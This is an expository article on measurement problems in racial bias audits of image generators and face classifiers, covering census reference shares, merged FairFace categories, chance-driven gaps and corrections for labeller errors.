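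Many auditors of text-to-image models treat census shares as the correct racial proportions for generated images, but the 2020 American census gives at least three shares for White people. People who chose only White and aren't Hispanic made up 57.8% of the population. Including Hispanic people who chose only White raises the share to 61.6%, and adding everyone who chose White alongside another race raises it to 71.0%. Depending on the share used, a generator whose pictures are 62% White overrepresents White people by about 4 points, roughly matches the population, or underrepresents them by about 9 points.

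The shares also change when the census office changes its methods. Contreras notes that the number of Americans with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9% to 10.2% of the population. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of this rise to better questions and coding. Over the same decade, the share of people recorded as White and no other race, including Hispanic people, fell from 72.4% to 61.6%. A generator whose output never changed could have matched the White share in 2010 and missed it by more than 10 points in 2020, partly because the Bureau had changed how it processed the forms.

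The audit by Mucher and colleagues has a separate census reference for each prompt. Its prompts use the occupations, surnames and places where each racial group is most strongly represented. This is a good way to find out whether a generator responds to such clues, but the resulting average distances don't describe a typical request.

The results for single prompts are more informative than the averages. For the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, all three generators came within 0.1 of the census. They did badly on names that many Black Americans share with White Americans, such as Charles. All three drew too few Black people overall. Imagen 4 Fast was the worst at this, and drew too few whenever the census share of Black people was above 5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest from the census overall, partly because it drew many Asian people, including as chief executives and actors.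 Mucher and colleagues observe that its output looks more like the world's population than America's, so it might have scored better against a different reference population.

The categories used to label the pictures don't quite match those in the reference data. Gemini had to label the pictures without category definitions. The census figures count a Lebanese American as White, but Gemini could reasonably answer "Other". They count an Indian American as Asian, and a model might or might not use the same label. The three references also come from different years. The surname shares date from the 2010 census, while the shares for occupations and places come from surveys in 2022 and 2024, after the Census Bureau had changed how it codes race.

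The most fundamental mismatch is that audits measure perceived race, while the census records how people identify themselves. A generator could reproduce an American town perfectly, including the 20% of its people who call themselves Latino. If a labeller recognises only half of those people as Latino, roughly as the American students did with studio portraits, and puts the rest in other categories, the audit will find 10% Latino faces and a distance of 0.10 from the census, even though the generator made no error. Gemini, as a labeller, tends to apply the Hispanic label too often, so no simple adjustment can correct the published distances.

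These flaws matter most for the Hispanic figures and for small differences, such as the 0.002 gap between Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast. They are unlikely to explain why Imagen generated so few Black people, because "Black" is among the categories that general-purpose classifiers handle best, and the shortfall appeared in every prompt where the Black share in the census was not small.

### A reference for the whole world

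No office publishes the racial makeup of the world, so the team behind *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* had to construct it. They took the United Nations' population figures for 2024 and assigned whole regions to one of their four categories:

| Category | Regions |
|---|---|
| White | Europe, Northern America |
| Black | Africa south of the Sahara |
| Asian | East and Southeast Asia |
| Others | Everywhere else, including India, Latin America and the Caribbean |

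For the United States and Canada, they replaced this rule with shares from national statistics, which they say made the estimate much more accurate. The estimate put White people at about 11% of the world's population and Black people at 16.9%. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia hold about 29%, which leaves roughly 43% for "Others".

Outside those two countries, the method assigns race by geography rather than self-identification, so white South Africans count as Black. It puts all Brazilians in "Others", including the 43.5% who identified as white in Brazil's census and the 10.2% who identified as black. It also puts Haitians and Jamaicans there, and would do the same with Australians if applied as described.

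The FairFace classifier sorts the generated pictures by appearance. It would probably count a picture of a light-skinned Argentine as White, whereas the reference counts every Argentine under "Others". A set of pictures that matched the world's population exactly would therefore seem to contain too many White people. But Latin America and the Caribbean have about 8% of the world's people, so moving all of them to "White" would raise the reference's White share only from 11% to 19%. Three of the eight generators drew White people in more than 80% of their pictures, so no plausible correction to the reference would make their results look balanced.

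A more serious weakness is that "Others" is the largest category in the reference. Nearly all the generators hardly ever produced it, which may be the biggest gap in the audit, but readers can't tell from the four-category list whether the missing people are Indian, Latino or Middle Eastern.

Wei and colleagues also repeated the comparison using American and European statistics for the four Western models and Chinese statistics for the four Chinese ones. White faces then looked less overrepresented in the Western models, and FLUX and SANA came closer to matching their regional statistics. Most of the Chinese models still produced too few Asian people.

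About 90% of the faces from Hunyuan, a Chinese model, were Asian, some 60 points above the world share. But the model is almost exactly right when compared with China's population, which is about 91% Han Chinese. That figure is an imperfect target because Han is one of China's 56 official nationalities, not a race. Many of the other 9%, such as Zhuang, Koreans and Mongols, would also count as Asian in FairFace, so the proper target would be somewhat above 91%.

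## What merging categories does to a bias score

Fairness researchers choose racial categories even more freely than census offices do. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) reviews 60 papers on race presented at a leading fairness conference between 2018 and 2020, and finds 14 different lists of categories. The most common list, used in 11 papers, included only Black and White people. Other papers divided people into White and non-White, into Black and non-Black, or by skin tone, and some changed their list partway through.

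Only about a fifth of the papers gave any reason for their choice of race categories. Some said that their algorithm could handle only two groups or that the data had no better categories, and others cited earlier work. Abdu points out that papers can reasonably use different categories, since different problems concern different groups. But this justifies a paper's choice only if the paper explains why its groups suit its problem.

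Studies differ in the race categories they use even when they draw on the same data. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 69 papers that used the COMPAS records of Florida defendants, which have six race categories. The 59 papers that explained how they handled race did so in eight different ways. Thirty-eight discarded some defendants, 20 merged groups, and one used the data unchanged. Fifty-three papers were left with only two groups. Only the paper that used the data unchanged kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

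### Shorter lists made from FairFace

Audits of text-to-image models shorten the seven-category scheme in several ways. All the lists below merge East Asian and Southeast Asian, but they differ in how they handle the Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian categories.

| FairFace label | Six-group list | "Broad White" list | "Others" list | Reduced list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | White, Middle Eastern and Latino | White | White |
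| Middle Eastern | Middle Eastern | White, Middle Eastern and Latino | Others | Left out |
| Latino | Latino | White, Middle Eastern and Latino | Others | Left out |
| Indian | Indian | Indian | Others | Indian |
| Black | Black | Black | Black | Black |
| East Asian | Asian | Asian | Asian | Asian |
| Southeast Asian | Asian | Asian | Asian | Asian |

The broad White list appears in Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, who retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw more varied people. They merged categories because classifiers "struggle to distinguish" some of them. *FairGen* (2024), which presents another method for the same purpose, uses the same four groups and prompt wording. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, reused Shen and colleagues'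 list and classifiers. Both papers also say that FairFace has eight race categories, although it has seven, so the later paper seems to have copied the mistake along with the list.

*Embedding Arithmetic* switched from the six-group list to the reduced one because its classifier often mistook Latino and Middle Eastern faces for Indian. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* used its "Others" list because of similar errors. It acknowledges that the merger limits the representation of groups that already face persistent discrimination. It adds that earlier fairness work also used coarse racial groups, but one of its two examples, *Gender Shades*, sorted people by skin type.

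If Middle Eastern and Latino are merged with any other category, the errors in these two studies are a reason to choose Indian. They don't support the broad White list, which merges the two groups with White and keeps Indian separate. Shen and colleagues trained their own classifiers, which may have made different mistakes, but readers can't tell from the phrase "struggle to distinguish" which categories those classifiers confused.

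A paper may also shorten the merged group's name. Plitsis and colleagues report that, for a standard set of job prompts, 77% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were "White", compared with 28% from the retrained version. The classifier's category also includes Middle Eastern and Latino people, so if the classifier is right, these figures are upper limits on the share of White faces. A reader who knows only the column heading would compare them with White shares from other audits.

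### A balanced generator can look biased

Suppose that an image generator draws exactly one seventh of its people from each FairFace category. On the seven-category scheme it matches equal shares perfectly. If an auditor merges the labels into the broad White list and still expects equal shares, the same pictures give this result:

| Group | Share of pictures | Equal shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
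| White, Middle Eastern and Latino | 3/7 | 1/4 | 5/28 |
| Asian | 2/7 | 1/4 | 1/28 |
| Black | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/28 |
| Indian | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/28 |

The differences add up to 12/28. The total variation distance is half of that, 3/14, or about 0.21. To reach the target, the auditor would have to move about 21 of every 100 pictures to a different group, even though the generator is perfectly balanced on the longer list.

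The "Others" list also gives 0.21, because it too merges three categories into one group and two into another. The six-group list gives 0.12. If the auditor discards the Latino and Middle Eastern pictures from the reduced list, pictures of Asian people make up two fifths of the rest and the distance is 0.15.

The distance rises because the target has changed. Equal sevenths ask for 14% Black faces and equal quarters ask for 25%. If the auditor had merged the target in the same way as the pictures, it would have become 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7, and the distance would have stayed at zero. Merging both sides can never increase the distance, because for any two categories with picture shares p₁ and p₂ and target shares q₁ and q₂,

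$$|(p_1+p_2)-(q_1+q_2)| \le |p_1-q_1|+|p_2-q_2|$$

Merging two categories leaves the score unchanged if the generator draws too many people from both or too few from both. If it draws too many from one and too few from the other, the errors partly cancel, which lowers the score. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* compares its pictures with an estimate of the world's population. Its distances for race range from 0.23 to 0.74, excluding the most biased model. With accurate labels and reference data that used the same categories, a finer list of race categories would have left these distances the same or made them larger.

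Merging can also make an unbalanced generator look perfect. A generator that drew equal numbers of White, Black, East Asian and Indian people, and nobody else, would match equal shares on the broad White list. On the seven-category scheme, its distance would be 3/7, or 0.43, because three groups are missing. No generator can meet both targets, because equal shares on the broad White list give Black and Indian people 25% each instead of 14%. Even if a generator met that target and divided each merged quarter evenly among the original categories, its distance from equal sevenths would be 0.21.

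Merging categories affects how developers change their models, as well as how auditors measure them. Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to show four race groups in equal proportions. *Embedding Arithmetic* steers a generator with 14 stored directions, one for each of two genders, four races and their eight combinations. None of the directions is for Latino or Middle Eastern people, so the method can reach a top diversity score without generating any images of them.

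Shen and colleagues measured bias by the average difference in share between all pairs of groups:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}|f_i-f_j|$$

The race bias score is calculated from four groups' shares of the pictures, and a lower score means less bias. The original model scored 0.42, and two retrained versions scored 0.12 and 0.09. A generator that produced all seven FairFace categories equally often would score 1/6, or about 0.17, so it would rank as more biased than both retrained models.

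The highest possible score also depends on the number of groups, K. If every picture shows the same group, the formula gives 2/K, which is 1 for two groups, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for eight. The original model's scores were 0.67 for gender (two groups), 0.42 for race (four) and 0.21 for the two combined (eight). The gender score is the highest of the three but the lowest relative to its maximum, at 67% compared with 84% for the other two.

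### The same classifier with a smaller gap

Merging affects accuracy scores differently, because a merged group's accuracy is an average of the original groups' accuracies. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's test of gender classifiers, the model trained on FairFace had a disparity score of 0.055. This is the base-10 logarithm of its accuracy for Middle Eastern men (99.1%) divided by its accuracy for East Asian men (87.3%).

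Keeping men and women separate, an auditor could apply the broad White list to these results. If the original groups are equal in size, accuracy for Asian men becomes the average of 87.3% and 90.9%, or 89.1%. Accuracy for White, Latino and Middle Eastern men becomes 97.8%. These are now the worst and best groups, and

$$\log_{10}\frac{0.978}{0.891}\approx 0.041$$

The disparity has fallen by about a quarter, and the gap between the best and worst groups has fallen from 11.8 percentage points to 8.7, although the classifier and its answers have not changed. A merged group's score is an average that lies between the scores of the original groups, so merging cannot widen the gap.

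The merged score depends on the assumed group sizes. If nine in ten of the Asian men were Southeast Asian, it would be 0.034, and if nine in ten were East Asian, it would be 0.048. Two audits with the same classifier and the same four groups could therefore report different disparities only because their "Asian" test faces came from different places.

Merging changes the models' ranking because it doesn't lower every score by a similar amount, as the other three models in the test show. The scores below again assume groups of equal size, with men and women kept separate.

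| Training data | Seven races | Broad White list | "Others" list |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| UTKFace | 0.127 | 0.120 | 0.097 |
| CelebA | 0.166 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| LFWA+ | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.353 |

With seven races, the UTKFace model is clearly more even across groups than the CelebA model. CelebA is slightly more even on the broad White list, but UTKFace is more even on the "Others" list. CelebA's worst result, 65.3% for East Asian men, rises to 71% when they are grouped with Southeast Asian men. Its best result, 95.8% for White women, is unchanged only on the "Others" list. UTKFace's highest and lowest results include those for Indian men (97.8%) and Indian women (74.2%), whom the broad White list keeps as separate groups. LFWA+'s score hardly changes because its worst result is for Black women, and no list merges the Black category with another.

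In a larger experiment that did not involve race, Simson and colleagues found that rankings were unstable. Nine papers had used a Portuguese bank's telemarketing records in seven different ways, varying in which version of the data they used, whether they compared people by age, job or marital status, and where they divided young from old. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models under each of the seven set-ups and ranked them, then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.747 for ordinary performance but 0.04 for fairness, measured by how far error rates differed between groups. Some of the set-ups compared different characteristics, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of merging, but it shows that a model's place in a fairness ranking may depend on choices that many papers barely mention.

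### Why more groups tend to produce wider gaps

Part of the gap that merging removes may be due to chance. A classifier's measured accuracy on a group depends partly on which faces are in the test, especially when the group is small. The group with the highest accuracy has probably had some good luck and the one with the lowest some bad luck, so the measured gap between them is, on average, wider than the true one. Having more groups also creates more chances for an extreme result.

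Suppose that a classifier is right 90% of the time for every group, and an auditor tests it on 1,400 faces. The true gap is zero, but the auditor should expect to measure roughly the following:

| Number of groups | Faces per group | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 350 | 3.3 points |
| 7 | 200 | 5.7 points |
| 14 | 100 | 10.2 points |

The last row shows the result when an auditor splits each of the seven race categories by gender. A 10-point gap would look serious in a published table, but here it is due entirely to chance.

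Chance probably explains much less of the 11.8-point gap in the FairFace test. Kärkkäinen and Joo used 21,000 faces, an average of 1,500 for each combination of race and gender. If every group were that size, chance alone would produce a gap of about 2 points. But the groups were very unequal in size, so the results for the smallest could be much less certain.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the largest gap, the ratio of best to worst, and the variance. They simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six measures exaggerated the true differences, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. This pattern may not hold when groups differ in size, because a list that includes a few tiny groups can be noisier than a longer list of large ones.

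For the variance, the size of the exaggeration is known, so an auditor can subtract it:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k-\bar Y)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{Y_k(1-Y_k)}{n_k}$$

Here Y is a group's measured accuracy, Ȳ is the average over the K groups, and n is the number of faces in a group. The first term is the ordinary variance. The second term estimates how much variance chance alone would produce. If the second term is larger than the first, the auditor reports zero.

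With 100 faces in each of four groups and accuracies of 94%, 90%, 88% and 84%, the first term is 0.00173 and the second is 0.00097, so more than half of the apparent variance is expected from chance. The correction reduces the typical spread, which is the square root of the variance, from 4.2 points to 2.8.

The problem returns when an auditor calculates a margin of error. A common method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the auditor's own results and measures how much the score varies between them. This resampling adds random noise to the noise already in the results. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 groups and no true differences, 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the correct answer, zero, even when they used the formula above. Also subtracting the resampling noise made the intervals contain zero more than 99% of the time. When true differences existed, these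 intervals contained the correct value in 93% to 95% of runs, close to the intended 95%.

The correction can change a conclusion about race. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which Americans in a 1994 census file earned over $50,000, and measured what share of the high earners it found in each of five racial groups. The ordinary method showed a statistically significant disparity, but after the correction its confidence interval included zero. White people made up 86% of the test data and Native Americans 0.9%, or about 130 people, and only the high earners in each group counted towards this measure. The test data included too few people to establish whether the model treated the groups alike.

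Sampling noise also affects audits of generated pictures. Shen and colleagues made 80 pictures per job to measure racial bias. With so few pictures, a generator equally likely to draw each of four groups would still score about 0.06 on their measure, so much of the best retrained model's 0.09 may be noise.

### What broad groups can hide

When a bias score falls after an auditor merges categories, the merge may have removed noise, hidden a real disparity, or both, and the auditor can't tell which from the merged score alone.

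The most direct evidence that broad groups hide differences comes from medicine. Hospitals use risk scores to estimate how likely a patient is to become seriously ill, and American records often list both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian". Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score model performance*, used about 418,000 emergency department visits to test five such scores on three outcomes. They compared 26 detailed groups and found disparities in how well the scores performed that the broad categories had concealed. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the differences within a broad category were often greater than those between categories.

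Chance alone should produce a wider spread across twenty-six groups than across a few. The average group had about 16,000 visits, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences among the larger groups, but some groups were presumably far smaller. The study shows that an average over "Asian" patients can mislead, but because it used hospital records rather than photographs, it doesn't show how often the same happens in face analysis.

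In Kärkkäinen and Joo's gender test, the model trained on UTKFace was 6.9 points more accurate on White women (86.4%) than on Black women (79.5%). Assuming the three groups are equal in size, merging Latino women (82.1%) and Middle Eastern women (73.0%) with White women would lower the merged group's accuracy to 80.5% and shrink the gap to 1 point.

For men, merging categories instead widens the gap between White and Black accuracy in the model trained on FairFace. The model's accuracy was 96.7% for White men and 95.8% for Black men, a gap of 0.9 points. Adding Latino and Middle Eastern men, for whom the model was more accurate, to the "White" category raises that category's accuracy to 97.8% and the gap to 2 points. Merging cannot widen the gap between the best and worst groups, but it can widen or narrow the gap between any two particular groups.

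Merging is easiest to justify when a group is tiny or when the labels are close to guesswork. Readers can learn very little from a result for 15 faces, and if a classifier often mistakes Latino faces for Indian ones, separate figures for the two may be misleading. But an auditor can still publish the detailed results beside the merged ones, since readers cannot recover results for seven groups from results for four. Simson and colleagues recommend reporting small groups with a measure of uncertainty instead of discarding or merging them.

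More pictures would reduce the effect of chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 85% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 680 faces from each of the two groups. FairFace's public validation set has 10,954 faces, or about 780 for each combination of race and gender if they are evenly spread, and an auditor of image generators can generate more pictures. But more pictures do not correct the errors made when the labeller puts faces in the wrong group, because the same kinds of errors also occur in a larger sample.

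## How wrong labels distort the measured gap

Wrong labels change the reported share of each racial group. They also change the error rate an auditor calculates for each group, because the group now includes people from other groups. An auditor who knows how often the labeller makes each kind of mistake can calculate both effects and sometimes correct for them.

### Reported shares

Suppose a collection contains 800 White faces and 200 Latino ones. The labeller correctly labels 25% of the Latino faces, about the same rate as the FairFace classifier on new photographs, and labels the rest White. It also labels 5% of the White faces Latino.

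| True group | Labelled Latino | Labelled White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| White | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The audit reports 9% Latino faces instead of 20%, even though the labeller is right about 81% of all faces. For any number of categories, the reported shares are the true shares passed through the confusion matrix:

$$o_j = \sum_k C_{jk}\,p_k$$

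Here p is the true share of category k, C is the probability that a face from category k gets label j, and o is the share the audit reports for label j. If j and k are the same category, C is the recall. With only two groups, the formula becomes

$$o = rp + f(1-p)$$

where r is the recall and f is the false-label rate, the share of other people's faces that wrongly get the label. In the example, 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.09.

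With this labeller, the reported Latino share can range only from 5%, when a generator draws no Latino people, to 25%, when it draws only Latino people. The labeller overstates the Latino share when the true figure is below 6.25% and understates it when the true figure is higher. If developers doubled a generator's Latino share from 10% to 20%, the reported share would rise from 7% to 9%, and they might conclude that their method had barely worked.

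Published scores often rest on raw counts of this kind. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, a method for reducing bias in image generators, used DeepFace to count people in five racial groups. They then scored how evenly the k groups appeared:

$$1-\frac{\sum_i |p_i-\frac{1}{k}|}{2(1-\frac{1}{k})}$$

The score is 1 when all groups have equal shares and 0 when everyone belongs to one group. In the two-group example, the true shares would score 0.40 and the reported shares 0.18. The account of the evaluation mentions no adjustment for DeepFace's mistakes.

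*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, also adds up labels from a vision-language model fine-tuned on FairFace. It calls the procedure a "practical approximation" and warns about "rare ambiguous or multi-person cases", although ambiguous cases are not rare for Latino faces.

### Measured gaps

Suppose an auditor uses the same 1,000 faces to test a system that makes errors on 10% of Latino faces and 2% of White ones, a true gap of 8 percentage points. Of the 90 faces labelled Latino, 50 are Latino and produce 5 errors on average, while the other 40 are White and produce 0.8. The error rate for this group is 5.8 out of 90, or 6.4%. The 910 faces labelled White produce 15 errors on Latino faces and 15.2 on White ones, a rate of 3.3%. The auditor would measure a gap of about 3 points.

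For two groups there is a short formula for this. Precision is the share of faces with a given label that really belong to the group, here 50/90 for Latino and 760/910 for White. If a and b are the two precisions,

$$\text{measured gap} = (a+b-1)\times\text{true gap}$$

The multiplier, 0.39 in the example, depends on the mix of faces as well as on the labeller. If only 5% of the faces were Latino, the same labeller's errors would shrink the measured gap to 1.3 points.

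The calculation assumes that, within each true group, the system's error rate is the same whether or not the labeller is right. This may well be false, because both programs process the same photograph. If the system makes more errors on dark skin, and the labeller mostly recognises Latino people who have dark skin, the system's errors will be concentrated among the Latino faces the labeller recognises. If blurred pictures cause errors in both programs, the system's errors will be concentrated among the Latino faces the labeller misses. The table keeps the system's 20 errors on Latino faces but changes how they are split between recognised and missed faces. Errors on White faces stay evenly spread.

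| Errors on recognised / missed Latino faces | Labelled Latino | Labelled White | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 15 (unrelated) | 6.4% | 3.3% | 3.1 points |
| 12 / 8 | 14.2% | 2.5% | 11.7 points |
| 0 / 20 | 0.9% | 3.9% | −3.0 points |

The true gap is 8 points in every row, but the audit can understate it, overstate it or show White people faring worse, depending on which Latino faces are mislabeled.

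### Car insurance in North Carolina

Both effects appear in a large set of real records. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used records for about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. They then used a program to estimate each voter's race from their first name, surname and ZIP code.

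Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when grouped by self-reported race. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, Xin and colleagues replaced each person's premium with the average for their self-reported group, then regrouped everyone by guessed race. This made the labelling mistakes unrelated to premiums within each self-reported group, and the gap fell to $1.71, as the formula for mixed groups predicts. They also prove that mixing alone cannot increase the overall spread between groups if equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction between every pair of groups.

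With the actual premiums and the guessed labels, however, the gap was $3.42, larger than the true one. The program used ZIP codes to guess race, and premiums also depend on ZIP codes, so its mistakes were related to the premiums. It tended to assign people to the group that dominated their neighbourhood. After adjusting for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by guessed race ($2.27) than by self-reported race ($1.74). For Hispanic voters, the guessed labels reduced the unadjusted gap from $3.55 to $3.32.

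Nobody in this study looked at a face, so the sizes of the errors don't carry over to audits of photographs. The mechanism still applies to those audits, because a labeller that relies on skin tone, clothes or image quality may be using the same features that affect the system under test.

### Whether the direction survives

*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared guessed race with the race reported by Uber users who had agreed to share it for research. Using the guesses led to substantial errors in the size of racial disparities, making them sometimes too large and sometimes too small. The guesses were still useful for finding which group fared worse, which might be enough for some auditors.

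That reassurance does not apply everywhere. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) compared seven methods on 267,212 American small-business loans from the pandemic for which borrowers had reported their own race. They measured racial gaps in how often borrowers used an online "fintech" lender. The method from the North Carolina study, which combines names with location, overstated the gap between Hispanic and White borrowers by more than 40%. NamePrism, which uses only names, understated it by about 30%. Three methods got the direction of the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers wrong.

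With three or more groups, wrong labels can reverse a measured gap even when the labelling errors are unrelated to the system's errors. Suppose a system errs on 10% of Latino, 9% of Middle Eastern and 2% of White faces. If half the faces labelled Latino are really White, the measured Latino rate is 6%. If only a fifth of those labelled Middle Eastern are White, that group's measured rate is 7.6%, so the system appears to do worse on Middle Eastern faces than on Latino ones. Comparisons between two minority groups are therefore riskier than comparisons between a minority and a majority whose label is mostly right.

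Even the most accurate labeller can distort the measured gap. In the loan data, the method that combined first names, surnames and location was the best overall at classifying individuals, but it came last of seven on two of the six racial gaps. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025) offer a method designed to estimate the gaps directly. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other known facts are taken into account. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that it came within a few percentage points of the true gaps among White, Black and Hispanic borrowers but did worse on gaps involving Asian borrowers, probably because Asian surnames also indicate a country of origin. The method needs surnames, so it can't be used on generated faces.

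### Correcting the shares

If the auditor knows the labeller's error rates, the two-group formula can be run backwards:

$$p=\frac{o-f}{r-f}$$

The true share is the observed share minus the false-label rate, divided by the recall minus the false-label rate. In the example, this is (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05), or 20%, which is correct. With seven categories, the auditor has to invert the whole matrix, which contains 42 separate error rates. If the labeller labels two groups almost alike, as it may with Latino and Middle Eastern faces, small mistakes in those rates can produce large errors in the estimated shares.

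Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested the two-group correction, but not on race. Mechanical Turk workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two older image generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, for gender and for black hair. The team also collected gender labels for about 2,000 faces from Stable Diffusion. By the workers' labels, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were women. With a classifier that was about 97% accurate, the measured share was 61.0%, an error of 3.2 points, or 4.98% of the true share. The correction gave 63.8% and cut the relative error to 0.62%. With the weakest gender classifier, which was about 86% accurate, the measured share was 53.2%, and the correction cut the relative error from 17.13% to 0.93%.

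Even a highly accurate classifier can distort the measured gap when one group is small. When prompted for the face of "an individual", Stable Diffusion produced pictures of women 18.6% of the time. CLIP's labels were right 98.7% of the time on average, but they put the share of women at 20.3%, because CLIP labelled some of the many men as women and mislabelled hardly any women.

Teo and colleagues also point out that the fairness improvements claimed in earlier papers, 0.32% to 2.35%, were smaller than the measurement error they found. This is a good reason to distrust the published levels, but the improvements may still be real. If a classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on faces from both generators, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by r − f, so for two groups the better generator still comes out ahead. The comparison fails if the second generator draws faces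 that are easier or harder to classify.

The same kind of correction can work when an auditor sees only group totals, which is all that advertising platforms report. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied audits that show two ads to the same audience and compare who receives them. In simulated ads, uncorrected labels hid real differences in delivery when the sample or the difference was small. Adjusting for the known error rates let auditors detect differences they would otherwise have missed.

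### Why the correction is fragile

The gender classifier's recall minus its false-label rate was 0.93, so the correction barely magnified errors in the reported share. In the Latino example, that difference is 0.20, so the correction makes errors five times as large.

If the labeller's true recall is 30%, not 25%, it will label 10% of faces Latino. An auditor who still assumes 25% will calculate a corrected share of (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.20, or 25%, instead of the true 20%. An error in the false-label rate matters even more here, because that rate applies to the 800 faces that are not Latino. If recall is 25% as assumed but the false-label rate is 7%, not 5%, the labeller will report 10.6% and the corrected share will be 28%.

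Chance adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 pictures, a reported share of 9% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. The correction widens that margin to about 9 points, so the corrected share is 20% give or take 9 points, even if the error rates are known exactly. The auditor would need about 13 times as many pictures to match the precision of a perfect labeller. If the reported share happens to fall below the false-label rate, the formula gives a negative estimate for the share of Latino people.

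Estimating recall precisely also requires labelling many pictures by hand. Mucher and colleagues labelled 300. If 20% of the people in a sample that size were Latino, there would be only 60 Latino faces, and with a measured recall of 25%, the true recall could easily be anywhere from 14% to 36%. The corrected share would then range from 44% at the lowest recall to 13% at the highest. Narrowing the margin on recall to 3 points would take about 800 Latino faces, or 4,000 pictures in total. An auditor who had labelled 4,000 of the audit's own pictures by hand could count the Latino faces directly, with a margin of about 1.2 points, and wouldn't need the correction. The correction saves work only when one set of error rates is used for many generators or prompts, which requires the rates to be the same for all of them.

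An auditor can correct the gap in a similar way, by working out which two error rates would produce the errors seen in each labelled group. When the system's errors are unrelated to the labeller's, this recovers the true 10% and 2%. In the second row of the earlier table, where they are related, it gives 27.5% for Latino faces and −2.4% for White ones. A negative error rate is impossible, so the auditor would know something was wrong, but a weaker relationship between the errors would produce plausible but false rates.

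### Real photographs and generated faces

Teo and colleagues measured their classifiers' accuracy on real photographs and found that it was a good estimate of their accuracy on generated pictures. Their two older generators were trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, so the real and generated faces were probably much alike. Accuracy on real photographs may not be a good estimate for race labels on pictures from current generators. The FairFace classifier's recall for Latino faces was about 25% on everyday photographs but seems to have been about three times as high on one set of generated portraits.

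Correcting an audit with the wrong one of these figures would give a badly wrong result. If 20% of the people a generator draws are Latino, and the labeller recognises 78% of them and mislabels 5% of everyone else as Latino, it will label 19.6% of the people Latino, which is close to the true share. An auditor who corrected this figure with the 25% recall from photographs would conclude that 73% were Latino.

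Measuring accuracy on generated faces avoids that mismatch but creates another. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* prompted two generators for groups of two to four people of the same race and gender, such as three Black women, and used the race in the prompt as the correct label. On the resulting 1,832 faces, the FairFace classifier and CLIP were 95% to 96% accurate on race, and DeepFace was 88% accurate. But naming a race may make a generator draw more typical faces than it would in most audits, where the prompts don't mention race. The check also counts it as a classifier error when the generator draws the wrong race and the classifier labels the face correctly.

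Error rates can differ even between prompts in one audit. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports no pattern in the FairFace classifier's errors that could plausibly explain its results. This is convincing for the rarity of Asian faces, because the classifier hardly ever confused Asian with White. It is less convincing for the finding that generators drew more White people when prompted with negative emotions such as sadness and fear. The classifier's recall for White faces was 70% for happy people and 80% for disgusted ones. If 80% of the people were White in both cases, the classifier would correctly label 56% of the happy people and 64% of the disgusted people as White, before counting other people mislabelled as White. Some of the difference between emotions may therefore come from the classifier, unless recall was low because the generators didn't draw White people when asked.

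### What an audit should publish

To correct the measured gap for wrong labels, readers need the full confusion matrix, as counts, rather than a single accuracy figure. They need to know which pictures it came from and whether the reference labels record self-identified race, other people's judgments or the wording of a prompt. They also need the number of faces given each label before the auditor merged or dropped categories, and the number of faces the labeller declined to classify.

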